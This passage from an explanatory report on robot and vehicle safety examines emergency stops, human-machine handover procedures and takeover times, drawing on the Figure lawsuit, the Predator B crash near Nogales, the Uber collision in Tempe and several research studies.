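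Gruendel's complaint alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator next to an employee and left a gash a quarter of an inch (6 millimetres) deep in its steel door, according to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. He says he then tried to have an emergency stop button added to protect staff near the robots, and that Figure cooperated at first but later more or less abandoned the work. According to Mike Kalil's blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the complaint also alleges that the company dropped an emergency stop certification and that employees stood close to robots without reliable stop controls.

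A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would disprove his allegations in court. No court had ruled on them when these reports appeared. The law firm DDG lists retaliation and wrongful termination among the legal claims, so a court could decide the case without establishing how well the stops worked. Gizmodo's summary doesn't mention anyone trying to stop the robot that hit the refrigerator.

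Whatever happened in this case, an assessor of any robot can ask to see the test records for its stop function, including tests with the main software frozen. A manufacturer that can only demonstrate the stop while everything else is working has not shown that the stop will work during a malfunction. The separate stop path described earlier addresses this problem.

### The stop comes too late

An arm moving at 2 metres per second covers 30 centimetres in 0.15 seconds, well before a person can react and press a button. Many injuries probably happen this quickly. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) analysed 77 severe accidents reported to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of them, which caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while the 23 accidents with mobile robots caused 27 injuries, mainly broken legs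 and feet. The study recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs and fingers, since a sensor designed to detect a whole body may miss a hand.

People who are supposed to be watching can also react too late. The safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 braked only after the impact.

A late stop can still save someone the robot has trapped if it comes within minutes. After the 1986 death, the factory therefore put a time limit on every programmed movement. If the arm takes longer than expected to move between two points, the system automatically cuts the drive power.

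In 1984, the die-casting robot went through 27 steps in about a minute, or one every 2.2 seconds on average. By a rough calculation, a five-second limit on a typical step would have cut the power long before the neighbour began to wonder about the hissing, but it might not have freed the operator. Sanderson and colleagues mention an American manufacturer whose robots reversed after hitting an unexpected obstacle, which would release a trapped person but could catch somebody on the other side.

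A robot that keeps pushing against a stuck casting until an operator intervenes will probably do the same to a person, so jammed parts are an early warning of this hazard.

### The robot restarts with someone inside

Stopping the robot doesn't keep the cell safe if anything can start it again. In one of the deaths in Japan that Sanderson and colleagues describe, a worker started a welding robot while another man was still within its reach, and the robot pushed him into the fixture holding the workpiece.

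Machines can also move unexpectedly without a colleague pressing a button, as in three later NIOSH investigations that Layne summarises. In the first, a robotic platform struck the victim after a light sensor was accidentally tripped. In the second, an injection moulding machine began its automatic cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. In the third, a laser-guided forklift started up again and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. None of the victims had properly shut down and locked out the equipment. Similarly, in 2023, a Cruise driverless car moved off again on a public street with a woman underneath.

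An interlocked door can't prevent a restart if a worker closes it from inside the machine. On 5 February 2019, a worker troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and shut its interlocked door, and the robot arm struck the worker and ruptured their intestines. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, which is based on an OSHA accident record, doesn't explain why the worker closed the door or what set the arm moving. The laser may have needed a closed door to run, in which case the worker couldn't have found the fault with the door open.

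Lock-out is the usual protection for work that doesn't need power. Each person who enters switches off the energy supply, fastens a personal padlock to the switch and keeps the key. Nobody can restore the power until the last person has come out and removed their lock. The workers also have to release any energy still stored in the machine, such as hydraulic pressure or the weight of a raised arm.

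Technicians sometimes have to troubleshoot a robot with the power on, so they rely on reduced speed and enabling devices for protection. Etherton and Collins suggest posting a qualified person at the control panel to keep others from starting automatic operation, but warn that the two people can misunderstand each other. A technician who calls "ready" from inside the cell might mean that they are ready for the robot to move, or that they are ready to come out.

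If the maintenance log lists 40 repairs in a month and the padlocks by the switch are covered in dust, people are relying on the robot to stay still instead of locking it out. Moving the switch from a distant electrical cabinet to the cell entrance would let them lock out the robot in seconds, and more people would probably do it for a short job.

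## Carrying out a handover of control step by step

A stopped robot often needs a person to get it going again, and a robot that can't stop safely may need one sooner. The designer must decide who may start the handover and what the person and the robot each do until it is complete.

### Who starts the transfer

An operator who starts the transfer is already paying attention, knows why control is changing and can act on things the robot can't sense, but this works only while somebody is watching. If the robot starts the transfer, the operator is free to do other work, provided the robot can detect its own difficulties. In a *mixed-initiative* system, either can start the transfer. This should cover both weaknesses, but the operator's choice of who should drive may then conflict with the software's.

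In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) tested whether operators switch at sensible moments. They had 23 people take a simulated robot through a maze and back. In one stretch, artificial noise in the laser scanner disturbed the automatic navigation. In another, the operators had to judge whether pairs of drawn objects were identical, which distracted them from driving.

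With a joystick alone, the trip took 430 seconds on average, with 2.4 collisions. Automatic navigation took 484 seconds, with 0.6 collisions. Operators who could switch between the two by pressing a button took 414 seconds, also with 0.6 collisions. The operators had all practised until they could finish a training course without a collision, and untrained people might switch less well.

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, then allowed software to switch as well. The software compares the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed an ideal planner would reach, and smooths the difference over time:

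E(t) = 0.06 × e(t) + 0.94 × E(t − 1)

Here e(t) is the current shortfall in speed and E(t) is the smoothed shortfall. When E(t) reaches about 0.07 metres per second, the software switches control between joystick and automatic navigation. It doesn't switch while the robot is reversing, since the robot is probably backing out of a tight spot. The software caps the shortfall at 0.1 metres per second, so a robot that suddenly stops has to stay still for about 20 updates before control changes.

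In simulation, 16 of the earlier participants finished in 374 seconds when both they and the software could switch control, compared with 392 seconds when only the software could and 419 seconds when only they could. The 419-second result came from their runs seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of the improvement. When both could switch control, the software also started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches per run.

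In a second experiment, with a real robot in a university building, 12 people tried every mode in varying order, which removed the problem of practice. Runs took 366 seconds with the joystick alone, 328 with switching by the operator and 350 with mixed initiative. Only the difference between the first two was statistically significant. Mixed initiative also led to 15 switches per run instead of 9, because the operators and the software kept taking control from each other, which Chiou and colleagues call a *conflict for control*. For example, an operator would drive closer to a hazard sign to read it, and the software would detect a lack of progress and switch to automatic navigation. The operator then switched back.

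Robot-initiated switching may also leave the operator less well informed. In *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025), a study from Bar-Ilan University in Israel, people supervised a robot in a simulated office while doing a second task. The work went more efficiently and felt easier when the robot decided when to switch, but the operators perceived their situation awareness as better when they decided. However, people who have just taken control may feel better informed than they are.

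These results suggest different rules for transferring control to the person and to the robot. Either the person or the robot should be able to start a transfer to the person. The software shouldn't take control from someone who is actively steering, unless a safety limit is at stake. It can reasonably take over from an operator who has given no input for a while, which seemed to help in the simulation.

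### When the robot should ask for help

A robot that asks for help needs some measure of its own confidence. In *Effective Human-in-the-loop Control Handover via Confidence-Aware Autonomy*, Crockett, Ruvane and colleagues compared four such measures in a simulated maze where a four-legged robot looks for a tennis ball and avoids a trap. The robot learns by trial and error, estimating how much reward each action will eventually bring. The researchers stopped its training early in 200 versions of the maze, so that about 8% of its choices were bad.

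They tried the following measures:

- **Visit count.** The robot is confident in places it visited often during training.
- **Choice difficulty.** It is confident when the best action has a much higher estimated value than the second best.
- **Gaussian choice difficulty.** This makes the same comparison but allows for the uncertainty in each estimate.
- **Historical upper confidence bound.** The robot keeps its last 20 estimates for a choice and calculates a high but plausible value from them. It is confident when its current estimate is close to that value, meaning that the estimate has settled.

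For each measure, the robot asked for help in the 15% of situations where its confidence was lowest. The historical measure worked best, flagging 83% of the bad choices, compared with 67% for choice difficulty and 29% for the Gaussian version. Visit count did worst overall, because the robot had been near its starting point so often that its confidence there was always high.

Even the best measure flagged about 9% of the good choices. Because good choices were far more common than bad ones, roughly 55% of the flagged situations needed no help. An operator who finds more than half of the requests unnecessary may start answering them without looking.

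In a follow-up, seven people played a memory game while supervising the robot. The robot found 24 balls in two minutes when it sounded an alarm and waited for help, and 19 when the players had to notice its problems themselves. The result is plausible, but seven people are too few to confirm it. Some players watched the robot and neglected the game, while others left the robot stuck.

The maze had only 480 combinations of position and direction, so the robot could keep a training record for each. A robot in a warehouse will meet situations that no such record covers. ThriftyDAgger, an algorithm that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2021, therefore uses two triggers for a handover. It measures *novelty* by training several versions of the robot's control policy and comparing their proposed actions, which tend to differ in situations absent from the training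 data. It measures *risk* by estimating how likely the robot is to complete the task from its current position.

The supervisor sets a target share of time for human control, such as 5%. The algorithm then adjusts both thresholds so that roughly this share of recent situations exceeds them. This way, the supervisor doesn't have to choose a threshold for a number with no everyday meaning.

The time an operator spends helping a robot can differ from the time budgeted. Crockett and colleagues flagged 15% of all situations, but the robot requested only 3.2% of its actions from a human because it rarely entered the flagged situations. On a bad day, a robot could instead need more help than the budget allows. Gao and colleagues point out that fewer interventions may save money, but withholding necessary help can undermine safety. The budget should therefore limit only requests that can wait. If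 someone might get hurt, the robot should ask for help regardless of the budget, and go to its safe state if nobody is free.

### Several robots and one operator

When one person looks after many robots, some requests will arrive while that person is busy. The wait grows much faster than the fleet. Suppose each working robot needs help about once every ten minutes, and the operator takes 40 seconds on average to provide it. If the requests come at random and the operator answers them in order, the average waits are as follows (the figures are invented, and the calculation uses a standard queueing formula):

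| Robots per operator | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|
| 6 | 16 seconds |
| 12 | 55 seconds |
| 24 | 5 minutes 30 seconds |

With 24 robots, the operator is busy 99% of the time and can't catch up after falling behind. A designer who doubles the fleet because the operator seemed to have spare time may therefore unexpectedly overload the operator.

A single event can also trigger many requests at once. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. No plausible number of spare operators would have been enough to handle so many requests at once.

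The queue should also put urgent requests first. A robot blocking a fire exit should go ahead of one that can't find a parcel, even if the parcel robot sent its request earlier. Each robot therefore has to include the reason for its request.

Two people can also split the work. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for training robot arms at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one pair supervises twelve robots. A floor operator walks among the robots with a small Bluetooth keyboard and can halt any of them for a takeover. A teleoperator sits elsewhere with a virtual-reality (VR) headset and steers. The floor operator can watch for trouble while the teleoperator is busy with one arm. The system also trains a model to predict when a takeover is necessary. Its examples are the moments when the floor operator pressed the key, so the model will probably also miss problems that the floor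 operator tends to miss.

### The Predator B crash near Nogales

On the night of 25 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection was patrolling the Mexican border with a Predator B, an unmanned aircraft. The pilot sat in a ground station in Arizona that had two nearly identical consoles. He flew the aircraft from the first, and a Border Patrol agent operated its camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could transfer control of the aircraft to the second.

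Each console had the same lever, but its function differed. On the console flying the aircraft, pushing the lever forward opened the fuel valve, and moving it to the middle closed the valve and shut down the engine. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually stood in the middle, which locked the iris. The pilot therefore had to push the camera console's lever forward to match the other one before transferring control.

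According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the first console froze shortly after the pilot started a new shift at the controls at 3 a.m. He told the agent he needed the other seat, and the agent left the room. He checked the ignition and the stability system on the second console but didn't use the checklist or match the levers. He later said he had been in a "hurry". When he switched consoles, the lever was in the middle position, which cut off the fuel. The aircraft glided down and crashed within 100 yards (91 metres) of a house, without injuring anyone.

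The NTSB's probable cause includes the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor. The pilot had permission to fly only with an instructor in the ground station, but the instructor was in a hangar across the ramp, and the pilot phoned him during the emergency. The checklist also called for a pilot at each console during a switch. The agency expected a technician to act as co-pilot and help with the checklist, but that didn't happen. The instructor arrived too late to help, looked at the console and said that the controls were in the wrong position.

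The pilot had flown the Predator B for only 27 hours, compared with 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console had no such lever to match. His training records show that he had not completed the modules on ground and air handovers, and they list no specific training in switching consoles.

More careful pilots would have reduced the risk but not removed it. The lever's normal setting for the camera was the worst possible setting for the engine. In July 2004, the engine of a similar aircraft operated by the US Coast Guard shut down after a switch between operating positions, but the crew restarted it. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the agency that owned the Predator, concludes that giving one lever two functions can create an unsafe condition if people don't follow the procedure.

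In the Nogales accident, control passed between two consoles rather than from a machine to a person. An operator who takes over a robot follows much the same steps, and the accident shows what can go wrong at most of them.

### Request and acknowledgement

A handover starts with a request for a person to take control of a named robot. Without this request, the operator has to infer the problem from its effects. In one incident, a pilot's console froze without displaying a fault message. The pilot noticed that its data had stopped updating, and a technician found a warning about the freeze on the other console.

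The person then *acknowledges* the request. Without this step, the robot can't distinguish an operator who is getting ready from one who is absent, and if two operators are on duty, each may assume the other is handling the request. The acknowledgement should require a deliberate action, such as pressing a key next to the robot's name, because a window that opens automatically on the operator's screen doesn't show that anyone has seen the request.

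An operator who has acknowledged a handover request still needs time to understand the situation before taking control, and the robot has to keep itself safe in the meantime.

Pilots who share a cockpit use a spoken procedure to hand over control. In the version that American flight instructors teach, the pilot who is flying tells the other pilot that they have the controls. The other pilot confirms this, and the first repeats the statement and checks that the other is actually flying. This guards against a misunderstanding in which both pilots let go of the controls or both try to steer.

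The spoken exchange wouldn't have been enough at Nogales. It establishes who is responsible but doesn't set any levers. That matters less in most cockpits, where the two pilots share one set of engine controls. The exchange also requires two people, and the Predator pilot was handing control to himself at the other console. Even with a second pilot there, the procedure would have had to include reading out the lever positions.

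### Matching the controls

Before control passes, the new controls must be set to match what the machine is already doing. Otherwise the transfer itself acts as a command, as it did when it closed the Predator's fuel valve. If a remote driver took over in a bend with the steering wheel straight, the car would leave the road. A robot arm that copies the position of the operator's hand would lunge 30 centimetres if the hand and gripper positions were 30 centimetres apart at the handover.

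A checklist works only if the operator reads it, and people skip checklists in an emergency. A change to the ground station proposed after the crash would block the transfer of control while the levers were in different positions. The NTSB couldn't assess whether it worked because the agency and the manufacturer had not released the details.

Such a block must show the operator which control is wrong and how to move it, or the operator will lose time guessing. It should also compare the new controls with the machine's actual settings rather than with the old console, since a frozen console may show outdated positions. In some systems, the designer can avoid the need to match controls, for example by making an arm follow only the change in the operator's hand position since the transfer.

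In *HELP*, when a takeover signal arrives, the arm's computer discards its queued actions and puts the arm in standby. Human control begins only once the data stream from the VR equipment is active. Without standby, the arm could receive the first few hand movements late or incomplete. Even with an active stream, the operator's hand may not match the gripper's position, so an arm that copies absolute positions needs a separate check that they match.

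### Transfer to exactly one controller

At the moment of transfer, one controller must lose authority over the robot and another gain it. If both have authority, their commands mix or alternate. If neither does, the robot continues its last command or does nothing.

If the robot still carries out actions it queued before the takeover, those actions can conflict with the operator's commands. *HELP* therefore clears the queue first. The system also sends the teleoperator's movements to only one chosen robot, because a second arm that received them would copy movements meant for a different table.

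As with a wireless stop button, the operator's screen should show which robot is connected. Changing to another robot should take a separate action.

### Confirmation

After the transfer, the new controller makes a small, harmless input and checks that the machine responds. The operator also checks the values the machine depends on, such as engine power or grip force. Checking engine power would probably have saved the Predator. The NTSB found that the second console was working and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the problem.

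The console made that difficult. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. His main display didn't show the engine data, because camera operators didn't need them. An alarm sounded, but every fault set off the same tone, and the technician thought it meant a satellite link had been lost. Since the pilot couldn't see the aircraft respond to his controls, he concluded that the second console had frozen too.

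A console that takes over a machine should automatically switch to the display for its new task. If the old controller still works, it should stay ready until the new one confirms that everything is in order, so that the operator can reverse a bad transfer in one step.

### Fallback if nobody answers

The robot needs a deadline for each request, after which it stops waiting and goes to its safe state. Without one, it may keep moving while it waits, or stand indefinitely in a place where it shouldn't be. The deadline has to leave enough time to reach that state. If a delivery robot has 20 metres of clear corridor ahead, drives at 1 metre per second and needs 1 metre to stop, it must start braking after 19 seconds at the latest, even if an operator has acknowledged the request and is still looking at the map.

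The fallback also has to work in the condition that made it necessary. If the Predator lost contact with the ground, its procedure was to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set route by itself. The pilot and the technician shut off the ground transmitter to trigger this procedure, because they thought both consoles had failed. But the aircraft couldn't climb without an engine, and it sank until the terrain blocked the radio link.

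The machine had a backup satellite link, but its computer switched this off to save the battery once the engine stopped. The automatic ignition worked only if the satellite system was on, so the procedure, the backup link and the restart all depended on the engine that had stopped. Designers can look for such dependencies by checking, for each fault that might lead to a handover, whether the fallback still works with the faulty part switched off.

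### Handing control back

Returning control to the machine takes the same steps in reverse, and people are likely to rush it because the problem seems to be over. The machine has to update its picture of the surroundings before it moves. If the operator has lifted a box out of the way, a plan from before the takeover may send the arm to where the box used to be. Someone may also be standing within reach, as in the accident at the shaving machine. The operator should check the area, select automatic operation deliberately and watch the first few movements.

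Crockett and colleagues returned control in two ways. When the humans started the transfer, they pressed the space bar to take control and pressed it again to return control once they were satisfied that the robot could manage. When the robot started it, the human entered a single move, after which the robot either continued by itself or sounded the alarm again. The second method keeps each intervention short, but a robot stuck in a difficult corner may call the operator back several times in a row. ThriftyDAgger avoids some of these repeated calls by applying a stricter test for returning control than for requesting help.

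Using one key to pass control in both directions is safe only if the software can't switch control by itself. If it can, the operator may press the key to take control just after the software has handed it over. The key press then gives control back to the robot while the operator believes they have it. Two separate buttons prevent this, because pressing "take control" has no effect when the operator already has control.

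Letting go of the joystick shouldn't return control to the robot, since the operator may have dropped it or fallen ill. In *HELP*, a robot that needs its workspace rearranged goes into a locked state while the floor operator works on the table. A lock in the ordinary software would not be enough to protect someone reaching into the workspace of a powerful arm, and the protective measures for maintenance would apply.

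### California's rules on outside authority

A driverless car may also have to give way to people who don't work for its operator, such as a firefighter who needs it moved off a hose. California's regulations set out how this should work. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted them on 28 April 2026, and the emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

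The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists three powers for emergency services:

- **Manual override.** First responders must have access to manual vehicle override systems.
- **A quick answer.** Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, including over a two-way voice link at the vehicle.
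- **An order to leave.** Local emergency officials can declare an area closed to driverless vehicles. Companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave it.

The California State Assembly describes the instructions and staff assistance for the override as duties that apply if a vehicle has an override system. This suggests that some vehicles may not have one, so a firefighter can't count on being able to drive every car away.

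The two time limits cover the early steps of the handover, not its result. Somebody has to answer the phone within 30 seconds, but the car may not have moved by then. The two-minute limit is for sending the order to leave, and a car in heavy traffic may take much longer to get out. Still, the rule on calls directly addresses the 53 minutes on hold during the power cut. It also requires the person who answers to have situational awareness of the vehicle, so a call centre that only takes messages wouldn't comply.

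Remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, follow first responders' instructions and bring the car to a controlled stop. The car can therefore have up to three controllers: its software, the remote operator and the firefighter in the driver's seat. A firefighter who has taken the wheel needs to know that neither the software nor the remote operator can move the car, and the company should be able to show this for each vehicle model.

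The regulations will also produce data on how long such handovers take. When a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a human has to drive it away or retrieve it, the company must report how many minutes the car stood there before a human drove it. The company must also report whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of its cars got stuck at the same time.

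## How long a person needs to take over

A robot that asks a person to take over needs a deadline for the response, and to set one, its designer needs to know roughly how long people take. In driving experiments, people have taken from under a second to more than 25 seconds, depending on how urgent the situation was, what they were holding and whether they had been given a time limit. There are very few measurements for other kinds of robot.

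### The parts of a takeover

Suppose a delivery robot requests help while its remote operator is reading a report. The operator then has to do several things:

1. Notice the alert.
2. Look at the right screen and find the robot.
3. Understand what is wrong, for example that a pallet blocks the corridor.
4. Decide what to do about it.
5. Put the report down and reach the controls.
6. Make the first effective movement, which ends the takeover time.
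7. Regain smooth control, which may take much longer.

The communication link adds delay in both directions, since the operator sees an old picture and the robot receives each command late.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes much the same stages for drivers. Researchers time them by recording when the driver's gaze moves, the eyes reach the road, the hands reach the wheel, and the driver steers or brakes. The stages overlap because a driver can reach for the wheel while still working out what is happening.

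Hands on the controls are poor evidence that a person is ready. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, note that the time drivers take to get physically ready hardly changes between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. They instead measure takeover time up to the first conscious input, which researchers usually define as a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. A robot that hands over control as soon as it detects a hand on the joystick may be responding to the reflex.

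### Takeover times in driving experiments

The widest range of take-over times comes from an experiment without any emergency. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people use an automated driving system in a simulator while they monitored it or read a newspaper. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when the system prompted them. Those who had been reading were slower on average, and their times varied more. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' advice that designers consider the whole range, not only the average.

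The 25.7 seconds doesn't show that anyone needed that long, since a driver could have finished the paragraph first without harm. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how fast drivers can take over and how fast they are motivated to. At the extremes, people who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while people who saw a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds. An earlier review that they cite found the same pattern with much shorter limits. Drivers with 3 seconds available took 1.14 seconds on average, and those with 7 seconds took 3.04.

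Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. To find out what makes people slower, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Comparison | Difference in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available rather than less | 1.35 s longer |
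| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand rather than alert* | 1.19 s longer |
| Other traffic rather than an empty road* | 0.49 s longer |
| Visual task with the hands free | 0.29 s longer |
| A takeover request rather than none | 0.58 s shorter |
| Second takeover rather than first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Sound or vibration rather than a visual signal alone* | 1.41 s shorter |

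(The rows marked with an asterisk rest on five studies or fewer.)

Holding something delayed drivers over four times as much as looking at something. A robot operator watching a second screen may therefore lose less time than one holding a tool or a cup of coffee. The second-takeover effect suggests that the experiments make people look faster than they would be at work. Participants in a laboratory test of automated driving expect to have to take over, perhaps several times in an hour, unlike an operator whose robot has not needed help for months.

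The figure of 2.72 seconds is an average of averages, so many drivers took longer, and it doesn't establish that those who were faster drove safely. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, a 2025 study of production-style driving systems in real vehicles, nevertheless describes it as generally considered the minimum time for a driver to regain control safely. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation of the same meta-analysis, warn that individual times could have been much longer than the means and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They also note that the analysis covered the time taken, not the quality of the takeover.

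*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two cars that reached the limits of their lane-keeping. One requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Hardly anyone can respond that quickly, so such a request helps only a driver who is already watching the road and has begun to steer.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues compare the meta-analysis with 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. They calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, with the manufacturers' averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The drivers were probably trained staff who expected the software to fail, so the difference from the simulator results may be due more to the drivers than to the cars.

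### Control after the hands are back on the wheel

A driver who has taken over may still drive badly for a while. *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, by Pampel, Large and colleagues, compared warnings given 5 and 50 seconds before automated driving ended. Sixteen people sat in a simulated motorway traffic jam at 40 mph (64 km/h), either playing Tetris on a tablet or monitoring the system. They couldn't take over early, so everyone given the same warning had the same time to prepare. The traffic then cleared and the drivers had control.

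In the first minute, drivers averaged 63.9 mph after the long warning and 60.7 mph after the short one. The researchers interpret the higher speed as a sign of better situation awareness, because drivers who had noticed the traffic clearing could speed up sooner. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Driving faster isn't necessarily driving better, and most measures of where the drivers looked didn't differ significantly.

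After the short warning, drivers who had not been playing took up to 25 seconds to settle into a steady lane position. Pampel and colleagues cite earlier work in which this took up to 40 seconds. Surprisingly, the Tetris players had no such unsteady phase. The game may have kept them more alert, or the other drivers may have turned the wheel to try to switch off the automation. The experiment's 16 participants are too few to tell which explanation is right, but the result is a reason not to assume that an idle operator is ready to take over.

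The machine may also respond differently than the person remembers. Kubota (2016), writing for Stanford University, describes a test-track experiment in which 22 drivers drove a 15-second course with a lane change, and the car drove itself back to the start each time. After four rounds, the researchers changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1, so that a small turn of the wheel had a much larger effect, as it does at higher speed. Although the drivers knew about the change and could try out the steering on the straight, they still wobbled and needed several rounds to readjust. When the researchers restored the original steering, the drivers had to adapt again and at first turned the wheel too little.

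The effect was modest, since nobody missed the lane change. But it came from changed steering in drivers who knew exactly what was happening, so a clear explanation on a display would not have removed it. An operator who takes over a robot arm after it has picked up a heavy part faces a similar change. The arm may respond more sluggishly than it did an hour before, so the operator should have room to make a few gentle movements before any delicate ones.

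Reacting quickly also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used the console of a da Vinci surgical robot as a driving simulator, with a 3D-printed steering wheel on its arms. The console suits handover tests because users can see the road only with their head inside it. Fifteen drivers kept their heads out and typed a text message while the simulated car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds. An alarm then sounded and they were given control 3 seconds before the car reached a pedestrian, who either stepped into the road or stayed on the pavement.

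Takeover times averaged 2.82 seconds in runs with a collision and 2.7 seconds in runs without one, a negligible difference. On average, the drivers used about nine-tenths of the available time before they touched the controls. Most collisions were with the kerb, which suggests hasty steering.

After each run, Levendovics and colleagues also asked the drivers about the scene, including the speed limit, the oncoming traffic and the colour of the pedestrian's trousers. In the last two of the four scenarios, drivers who answered more questions correctly had fewer collisions, but across all four the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that understanding the situation matters more than merely perceiving it. The evidence for this is thin, because a driver who has just crashed may remember less of the scenery, and recalling the colour of someone's trousers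 does little to show understanding. The result does support the more limited claim that an assessor who records only how quickly operators react will miss some bad takeovers.

### Why monitoring makes people slower

An operator who only has to watch may not be able to step in at once. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this with a navigation task in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). An expert system (a program that applies rules to reach a decision) gave participants varying amounts of help, from none to making every decision itself. Then the system failed, and the participants had to decide on their own.

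Participants took longer to decide after automated operation than after doing the task by hand, and full automation slowed them most. Their situation awareness had suffered because they understood less of what the individual facts meant together, though they still perceived those facts about as well as before. The loss was smaller when they kept part of the decision for themselves.

Endsley and Kiris considered several causes. People who watch a reliable machine become less vigilant and trust it too much, and automation may remove feedback they used to get from the controls. Endsley and Kiris thought the shift from active to passive processing most likely explained their own results. Someone who watches a computer choose a route can see the alternatives without doing the comparison that choosing for themselves would require. When the computer fails, they have to start that comparison from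 the beginning.

For a robot operator, this affects the understanding and deciding stages more than the noticing stage, so a louder alarm won't fix it. A designer could instead leave the operator some real choices during normal work, such as which shelf the robot should clear next. This takes time and reduces the number of robots that one person can supervise. The evidence comes from a laboratory task on a computer, so it can't be used to estimate how many seconds a person needs to take over a modern robot.

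### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with automated driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to monitor the software and intervene if necessary. The NTSB's report of 2019 reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator:

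| Time relative to impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s before | The sensors detected Herzberg, but the software didn't identify her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 s before | The software recognised a dangerous situation and began a built-in one-second delay, intended to prevent braking for false alarms |
| About 1 s before | The operator looked back at the road |
| 0.2 s before | The software sounded an alert and began to slow the car |
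| 0.02 s before | The operator took hold of the steering wheel, which switched off the automation |
| 0.7 s after | The operator braked |

The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit her. Uber's system had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the test software was driving.

The operator braked about 1.7 seconds after she looked up, which is faster than the average in the driving experiments. She braked late because she had not been watching the road. According to the NTSB, her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and the probable cause of the collision was her failure to monitor the road and the automation. The NTSB also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. In the autumn before the collision, Uber had reduced the crew in its test cars from two people to one.

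A rough calculation suggests that an alert at first detection would have left the operator a little over 4 seconds to look up and start braking. At that point the car was travelling at about 44 mph (just under 20 metres per second) and had some 110 metres left, of which hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would have taken about 28. A typical driver in the experiments would have reacted in time, but one of the slower ones would not. The NTSB likewise concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

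However, the software couldn't simply have sounded an alert at 5.6 seconds, because it hadn't identified the object as a person. Alerting the operator to every unidentified object would have produced constant false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to cover the situations that its software failed to recognise, but in those situations the software sends no takeover request. The takeover begins only when the operator notices the problem, and no software deadline can limit how long that takes.

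### Robot arms and remote operators

One of the few measurements for a robot arm comes from Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025), in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*. Their arm tightens the bolt of a clamp that joins two pipes, a job intended for places people can't easily go, such as nuclear facilities. If something goes wrong, the operator stops the arm and takes over with a haptic device, a hand-held stylus that moves the arm and lets the operator feel the contact forces.

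Over 20 trials, the operator took 3 to 10 seconds to go from stopping the robot to controlling it effectively with the stylus. The operator spent part of that time matching the controls, as described in the previous section, by turning the stylus to the same orientation as the arm's tool. Pagliara and colleagues say automatic alignment would save time but require better hardware and add another part that could fail.

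These 3 to 10 seconds are probably close to the best case. They exclude the time needed to notice the fault and decide to intervene, because timing began when the operator stopped the robot. The same experienced and specially trained person carried out all the trials and knew that the researchers had staged the faults. The robot was also on a fast local network. Even so, the slowest takeover took about three times as long as the quickest. In one trial, the arm collided with itself while under the operator's control, and the operator hadn't realised that it was about to.

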